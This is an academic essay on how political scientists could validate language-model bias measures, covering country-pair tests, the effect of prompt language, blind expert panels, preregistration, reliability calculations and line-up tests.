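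All seven models treated the contested pairs less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one version of Qwen3.5. Abboud and colleagues also measured how much answers vary for non-political reasons by rewording the opening line of a prompt while keeping the countries the same.

| What changed between the two prompts | Contested pairs | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|
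| Only the wording of the opening line | 2.54 | 2.25 |
| Which country was the aggressor | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| Difference | 1.24 | 0.57 |

Most of the unevenness was therefore unrelated to the countries. A researcher who saw only the 3.78 for contested pairs could have wrongly attributed all of it to the countries' history.

*Poli-Bias* also uses political science to make a testable prediction, which is better than using it to explain results afterwards. The researchers predicted that the models would be less even-handed about pairs of countries in active conflict. Following a standard dataset from conflict research, they defined active conflict as fatal clashes between two countries' forces since 2020.

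The size of the bias was harder to predict from history. Greece and Turkey have been rivals for generations, but their average score was only 3.13, compared with 5.33 for China and Taiwan. Abboud and colleagues suggest that some conflicts may feature more in the training text or trigger developers' safeguards. In 22.3% of contested pairs, the Qwen3.5 version with the largest gap dismissed the scenario as false for one country but not the other. Excluding pairs with such rejections lowered its score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its control score of 2.85.

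The direction of the bias is less certain. Answers that favoured one side usually favoured Ukraine over Russia (86%), South Korea over North Korea (89%), Israel over Iran (89%) and the United States over China (76%). But Claude judged which side each answer favoured, and some of these tendencies shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names from it. In the subset used for this check, the share favouring the United States over China fell from 79% to 54%. Claude may have been biased, or may have needed the names to understand the answers.

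### The language of the prompt

LABDet paired each model with one language and, where possible, one society. A chat model has no single language or society to pair it with, and its ratings can change with the language used. For example, DeepSeek rated Xi higher in simplified Chinese than in English, and Mistral favoured France only in French.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of language and model directly. They asked 11 chat models to write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a small classifier to tell that model's "for" texts from its "against" texts, then used it to score where the neutral ones fell between them.

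Language explained 62% of the systematic variation in these scores, topic 26% and choice of model 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. On immigration, neutral texts leaned toward the favourable case in French (+0.47) and away from it in English (−0.45), compared with the average for that topic. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61.

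Differences in model, language and topic accounted for only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was between texts that shared all three, mostly because their prompts were worded differently. Language explained about 7.4% of the total and the model about 1.4%, though the language effect may partly reflect the particular translations.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that a model adopts the values of the people who speak each language, against the World Values Survey on 11 topics and found no significant match. With only 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even in a single test, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The study also measures positions on topics rather than attitudes toward groups. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a chat model answering in Turkish will reflect Turkish attitudes.

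### What political scientists would need to know

Political scientists would need to know about a chat model's developer as well as the society to predict the model's scores. The most useful facts are what text the developer removed from the training data, what instructions it gave the human raters, and which subjects it trained the model to avoid. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. An expert on Russian media who didn't know this might expect the model to repeat official Russian views of Ukrainians.

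State influence can reach a model through its training text. Russian law suppresses some opinions, so Russian web pages can misrepresent what Russians think. A state can also pressure the developer. Chang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi mentioned avoiding comment on domestic policies. This suggests a rule from post-training, but it doesn't show who wanted the rule or whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Specialists in censorship and media control would be better judges of such cases than specialists in public opinion.

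They would also need the exact version of the model, the language of the prompt and whether the model reasons before answering, since each can change the result. Developers publish only some of this information, and outsiders usually can't study the base versions of closed models.

Where a base version is available, researchers should score it too. Otherwise, post-training gives them another way to explain any result. They could attribute a chat model's negative score for Syrians to prejudice it learned from the public, and a positive score to the developer having trained that prejudice away. Scoring the base model with a test that works on both versions would show whether there was a negative association for post-training to remove.

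## How can political scientists be used as blind judges?

Political scientists can act as blind judges by rating how a society regards each group before they see any scores from a language model, so they can't adjust their ratings to match the scores. Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. Köksal and colleagues compared finished scores with the literature, and the researchers who came closest to a blind test used members of the public as judges.

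### Two studies with blind judges

Spirling and Rodriguez (2019), in *Word Embeddings*, tested whether people find an embedding's associations as sensible as a human's. They chose ten political words, including "democracy", "immigration" and "welfare". For each political word, a hundred online workers each wrote ten words that came to mind, and the researchers kept the ten most common answers. They made a second list from an embedding model, using the ten words with the most similar embeddings. About 135 other workers then saw one word from each list, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fit the political word.

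score = probability that a judge chooses the computer's word / 0.5

A score of 1 means the judges had no preference. Embeddings trained on speeches in the US Congress averaged 0.69, so judges chose their words about 35% of the time. A ready-made set trained on Wikipedia and news averaged 0.86, so judges chose its words 43% of the time. These figures come from a working version, which gives 0.80 for the ready-made set in another passage. According to the abstract of the published article, *Word Embeddings* (2022), the ready-made embeddings again come close to human coders or surpass them.

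This design hides the source of each answer from the judges, and other studies could easily do the same. But a high score doesn't show that an embedding is unbiased or that it matches public opinion. An embedding could do well on "immigration" by reproducing a prejudice that the judges share.

In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a measure of group bias. A 2023 study had used embeddings to score how strongly German news associated ethnic and religious groups with fear or admiration. The 2025 study tested whether readers notice the same associations.

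The researchers assembled three sets of news sentences, one linking Italians to fear, one to admiration and one to neither. The links were indirect. For example, one sentence mentioned an Italian actor, and another called an actor's performance admirable. To check that the measure picked up these links, the researchers deleted every mention of Italians from the original news collection, inserted one set of sentences and trained the embeddings again. They did this 100 times per set, and the median scores were in the expected order.

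Then 1,937 members of a German survey panel each read 50 sentences from one of the sets. The researchers hid the study's purpose and asked the readers to pay attention to the journalists' language. Afterwards the readers rated how positively the sentences portrayed Italians, and how much admiration and fear the sentences expressed. The set a person had read explained about 20% of the variation in positivity ratings, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. These effects are large for this type of experiment, and the researchers had designed theirs to detect an effect of 2%.

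One of Müller and colleagues' registered predictions failed. Readers of the admiring sentences found the portrayal of Italians no less frightening than readers of the neutral sentences did. The researchers concluded that fear and admiration may not be opposite ends of one scale. The 2023 study had assumed they were, so the failed prediction revealed a specific weakness in the measure.

The predictions may instead have succeeded because readers responded to the gloomy tone of the whole fear set. Half of its sentences didn't mention Italians but contained words of fear, such as one about a mayor who "fears an escalation of violence". The study also covered only one group, which the researchers chose because its news coverage was balanced. They had to borrow some of the fearful sentences from coverage of Spaniards. They don't know whether the method would work for a group that readers already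 have strong views about.

### Naming the attitude

In both studies, the judges could read the relevant words. Political scientists rating attitudes toward Syrians would have no text to read, so the question should specify whose attitude they are rating, toward which group and in which year, such as "How warmly did the average adult in Turkey feel toward Syrians living there in 2019?"

The experts should answer separately about the public, the press and the state, because their attitudes can differ. A base model's scores may match the attitudes of the press more closely than those of the public. If the panel rated only public opinion, it could reject a measure that works.

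*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) shows how an ambiguous question can produce opposite ratings. Nine language models rated political parties in the Middle East and North Africa from −10 to +10 on several scales, including their attitude to the regime. For Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew and replaced the Syrian government, five models answered −9 or −10 and four answered between +7 and +8. Their written reasons agreed on the facts, but some referred to the old regime and others to the new one. Averaging the ratings would have placed the group near the middle of the scale, although no model had rated it there.

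"Syrians" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean refugees next door, people in Syria or the Syrian government. Written definitions help, though perhaps only modestly. When Gara gave two of the models definitions of the scales, the average gap between their ratings fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points.

### Choosing the experts and the groups

Each language needs its own panel, and each panel should include both nationals and foreigners. Evidence on how the two groups differ is mixed. V-Dem's methodologists found that experts rate their own country more harshly than foreigners do, whereas Bush and Platas (2025), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, found that nationals' ratings were usually more positive. They used V-Dem's data and their own survey of experts on Uganda, and found some support for three explanations: differences in information, different ideas of democracy, and bias in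 favour of one's own group. Since a panel could lean either way, researchers can at least report the averages for nationals and foreigners separately.

The experts should work alone and state their confidence, as V-Dem's do. If an expert skips a group, the researcher has to leave that rating blank. Entering a zero would record "I don't know" as "the public is neutral" and pull the panel's average toward zero. Gara keeps blanks and zeros separate for the same reason.

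The list should include groups toward which there is no obvious reason to expect bias, much as Abboud and colleagues included pairs of countries without a recent conflict. A strongly positive or negative score for such a group would be evidence against the measure. The researcher should test these groups separately, because experts will give them nearly identical ratings, so their order in the ranking will be mostly noise.

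### Registering the predictions

The researcher should deposit the ratings in a public registry, with a date, before running the model. The entry should also specify the model version, the test sentences, the exact word for each group and the result that would count as failure.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) is a recent example of the procedure, though without experts. The researchers first explored GPT-5's answers and turned what they found into two predictions, one of which was that language models understate how much societies differ. They registered both on April 13, 2026, before putting any questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both held for all three models. Registration doesn't prevent later changes, but it lets readers see them. In another analysis, the researchers replaced the registered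 statistic with one they found more informative, said so, and published the original in a supplement.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented except the significance threshold. A researcher has bias scores for 15 groups from a Turkish model, and a panel has rated the Turkish public's warmth toward the same groups. With 15 groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level.

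Suppose the ratings of any two experts correlate at 0.4 on average. This is the reliability of a single expert. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* experts:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one expert. For six experts it is (6 × 0.4)/(1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4/3 = 0.8.

Random error in the ratings also limits how well any bias measure can agree with them:

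highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the scores)

If the bias scores tracked Turkish attitudes perfectly and had no random error, they would still correlate with the six experts' average at only √0.8 ≈ 0.89. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8 too, the ceiling falls to 0.8. (A single sample can exceed the ceiling by luck. The formula is also meant for Pearson's correlation, so it is approximate for ranks.)

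| Experts | Reliability of their average | Ceiling if the scores have no random error | Ceiling if the scores' reliability is 0.8 | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The last column assumes that the scores have a reliability of 0.8 and would correlate with public attitudes at 0.7 if there were no random error. With one expert, even a measure this good has an expected correlation of only 0.40, well below the threshold of 0.52. With six experts, the expected correlation rises to 0.56, but the measure would still pass only about 58% of the time.

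Adding groups helps more than adding experts. Doubling the experts from six to twelve would raise the chance of passing from 58% to about 64%. Keeping six experts and doubling the groups from 15 to 30 would raise it to about 90%, because the threshold for 30 groups is only about 0.36. Köksal and colleagues used 30 groups for their comparison with English training text, so a list that long is feasible.

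The number of groups matters even more if the aim is to prove a measure wrong. A correlation below 0.52 is not enough, since good measures often fall below it too. The researcher could instead register a claim that the true correlation is at least 0.7, which implies an expected correlation of 0.56 with six experts, and reject the claim if the 95% interval around the result is entirely below 0.56. If the result is 0.1, the researcher can't reject the claim with 15 groups, where the interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.58, but can with 30 groups, where it runs from about −0.27 to 0.44.

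These calculations assume that the experts' errors are independent. Mistakes that the experts share would make them look more reliable than they are.

Before averaging, the researcher should also look at where the experts disagree. Six ratings of Ukrainians scattered around zero suggest that the experts know little, whereas three high and three low ratings suggest that they understood the question differently or know different parts of the public. Asking them to explain each rating in a sentence would help to distinguish these causes. In Gara's study, three language models classified the causes of disagreement in the 22 most divided ratings of attitudes to the regime. They attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about definitions.

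### A line-up of rankings

Experts can also judge finished scores blind if the researcher hides the real scores among fake ones. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, proposed this method for graphs and modelled it on the police line-up. A viewer sees the graph of the real data among graphs of simulated or shuffled data and picks the one that stands out. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, explain that if the real graph contains no pattern, a viewer who has never seen it has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it from 20 graphs.

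To test a bias measure, the researcher would show experts the model's ranking of 15 groups with its scores, along with 19 copies in which the same scores are assigned to the groups at random. The experts would choose the version that best fits Turkish public opinion. If they couldn't pick out the real ranking, the claim that it makes historical sense would be doubtful. Experts who have read the LABDet paper couldn't judge its results this way, because they might recognise them.

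Shuffling all the groups would make the task too easy. Anyone who knows that Armenians belong near the bottom could rule out most of the copies, and the measure would pass even if the rest of its ranking were random. The researcher should keep the two or three most predictable groups in place in every copy and shuffle the others. The test then covers the middle of the ranking, where expert knowledge is most needed and probably weakest.

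The six experts' choices are not independent evidence, because a meaningless ranking that looks plausible by luck could fool all of them at once. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) describes a line-up in which 11 of 73 observers picked the real graph, and reports a *p*-value of 0.0171. If the 73 choices had been independent, the probability of 11 or more observers picking it by luck would have been only about 0.001. The published value is probably larger because the observers all judged the same graphs. The simplest safeguard is to treat the panel's most popular choice as a single pick, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right by luck.

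In a variation, researchers could test the historical explanations. Buja and colleagues suggest showing people graphs that contain no real pattern and counting the patterns they report. A researcher could give political scientists a mixture of real and shuffled rankings, tell them that some are fake, and ask for the best historical explanation of each. Other experts would rate how convincing each explanation is without knowing which rankings were real. If nine in ten shuffled rankings received a convincing explanation, then by Bayes' rule a convincing explanation of the real one could raise the odds that the measure works by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Nobody has measured this proportion for LABDet, although the argument from history depends on it.

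If a researcher already has blind ratings, a line-up adds little as a significance test. Li and colleagues advise against using one when an ordinary test is adequate, because human judges take more time and money. A line-up is more useful when a researcher wants to claim that a ranking "makes sense" and has no ratings to compare it with.

### What a panel would cost

Spirling and Rodriguez paid online workers $3 each to write associations and $1 each to act as judges, so 100 writers and 135 judges cost about $435 before fees. A panel of specialists would cost more, but not a prohibitive amount. Six experts for each of LABDet's six languages would make 36 people, and two hours of work from each at $100 an hour (an invented rate) would cost $7,200. Recruitment would be a bigger problem than cost, because the Dutch panel, for example, would need six people who know how the Dutch regard 30 nationalities.

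Other validation methods are not necessarily quicker. The main computation for the study of German news took Müller and colleagues seven days, and a robustness check took about five weeks on a university computing cluster.

Researchers could spread the cost of a panel by reusing its ratings, since a panel's view of Turkish attitudes in 2019 can be used to validate any number of bias measures. But once the ratings are public, developers may adjust their measures to match them, and the ratings would then no longer be external evidence. Researchers could prevent this by publishing the ratings for half of the groups and keeping the rest secret for testing.

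### Experts or members of the group?

Krippendorff, whose work on content analysis Müller and colleagues cite, recommended checking ordinary coders against subject experts, such as political professionals for political texts. Müller and colleagues chose a general audience instead because they wanted to know what news conveys to ordinary readers. They note that Italian immigrants might read the same sentences differently from the German majority, and that a study of potential harm should recruit more people from the groups concerned.

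The choice of judges depends on the question. Syrians in Turkey know what landlords and officials say to them, and they may notice demeaning phrases that a political scientist would miss. But they meet only part of the Turkish public, which may not be representative. Political scientists can better estimate the average attitude and compare it across 15 groups, since members of any one minority could not know much about most of the groups. It would be sensible for political scientists to predict the ranking and for members of each group to judge whether the model's texts about them are insulting.

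Members of the majority can also answer for themselves. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, 40 Dutch speakers did a word-association task worded almost the same as the one given to language models. They matched Straattaal and Standard Dutch words with the name of someone with or without a migration background. Their answers give a more direct comparison than an expert's estimate of what Dutch people think. But only eight of the 40 spoke Straattaal, too few to say much about how its speakers differ from everyone else.

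### A language model on the panel

Language models are cheap and fast, will rate any number of groups, and do some of political scientists' work well. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) conclude that models can locate policy positions in political texts better than experts can. Rating public attitudes is different because the model is given no text to analyze and must rely on what it learned in training.

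Gara's study is the closest test of a panel made of models. In June 2026, nine models from eight American and Chinese companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3, rated 80 parties. Gara treated each model as one fallible expert and took the median of their ratings. The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, and each model's average correlation with the others was between 0.85 and 0.90. If the models were independent experts, the reliability of their average would be about 0.98 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

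The nine models aren't independent raters, because they learned from overlapping text. Gara stresses that their agreement shows reliability, not validity. The only human ratings so far are Gara's own, and Gara also wrote the definitions the models followed. Including models from different countries doesn't guarantee variety either. On every scale, the gap between American and Chinese models was at most 0.29 points larger than the usual gap between models from the same country. This could mean that neither group has a national bias, or that all nine models share the same one.

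In a small trial, one model rated parties again using documents such as party platforms. The new ratings correlated with its earlier ones at only 0.65 and differed from them by 3.7 points on average, whereas each model differed from the rest of the panel by an average of 1.9 to 2.3 points. Changing the evidence thus affected the ratings more than changing the model, which suggests that much of the agreement arose because the models had learned similar things about the parties in training. Agreement was also weaker on questions specific to the region, such as pan-Arabism, than on familiar ones such as religion and the state. Models may similarly agree about well-known attitudes and be least reliable where experts are scarce.

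Using a chat model to validate a bias measure can be circular, because the chat model may share associations with the model under test. It has probably also been trained on political science. In *Mapping aideology*, GPT-3.5 was given only the names and countries of European parties and chose the more right-wing party in each pair. The resulting ranking closely matched the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on ideological scales. GPT-3.5 may have judged the parties well, or it may have repeated what experts had already published about them. A current chat model could even have been trained on LABDet's scores, which have been public since 2023, in which case it would not be a blind judge.

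Researchers should therefore keep a language model's ratings out of the panel's average. The model can still help before the experts start, since a split like the one over Hayat Tahrir al-Sham would reveal an ambiguous question in time to rewrite it. Its ratings could also serve as a baseline. If the experts' ratings no longer correlate with the bias scores once the researcher controls for the model's ratings, the agreement may reflect only what the rating model and the model being tested both learned from the same text.
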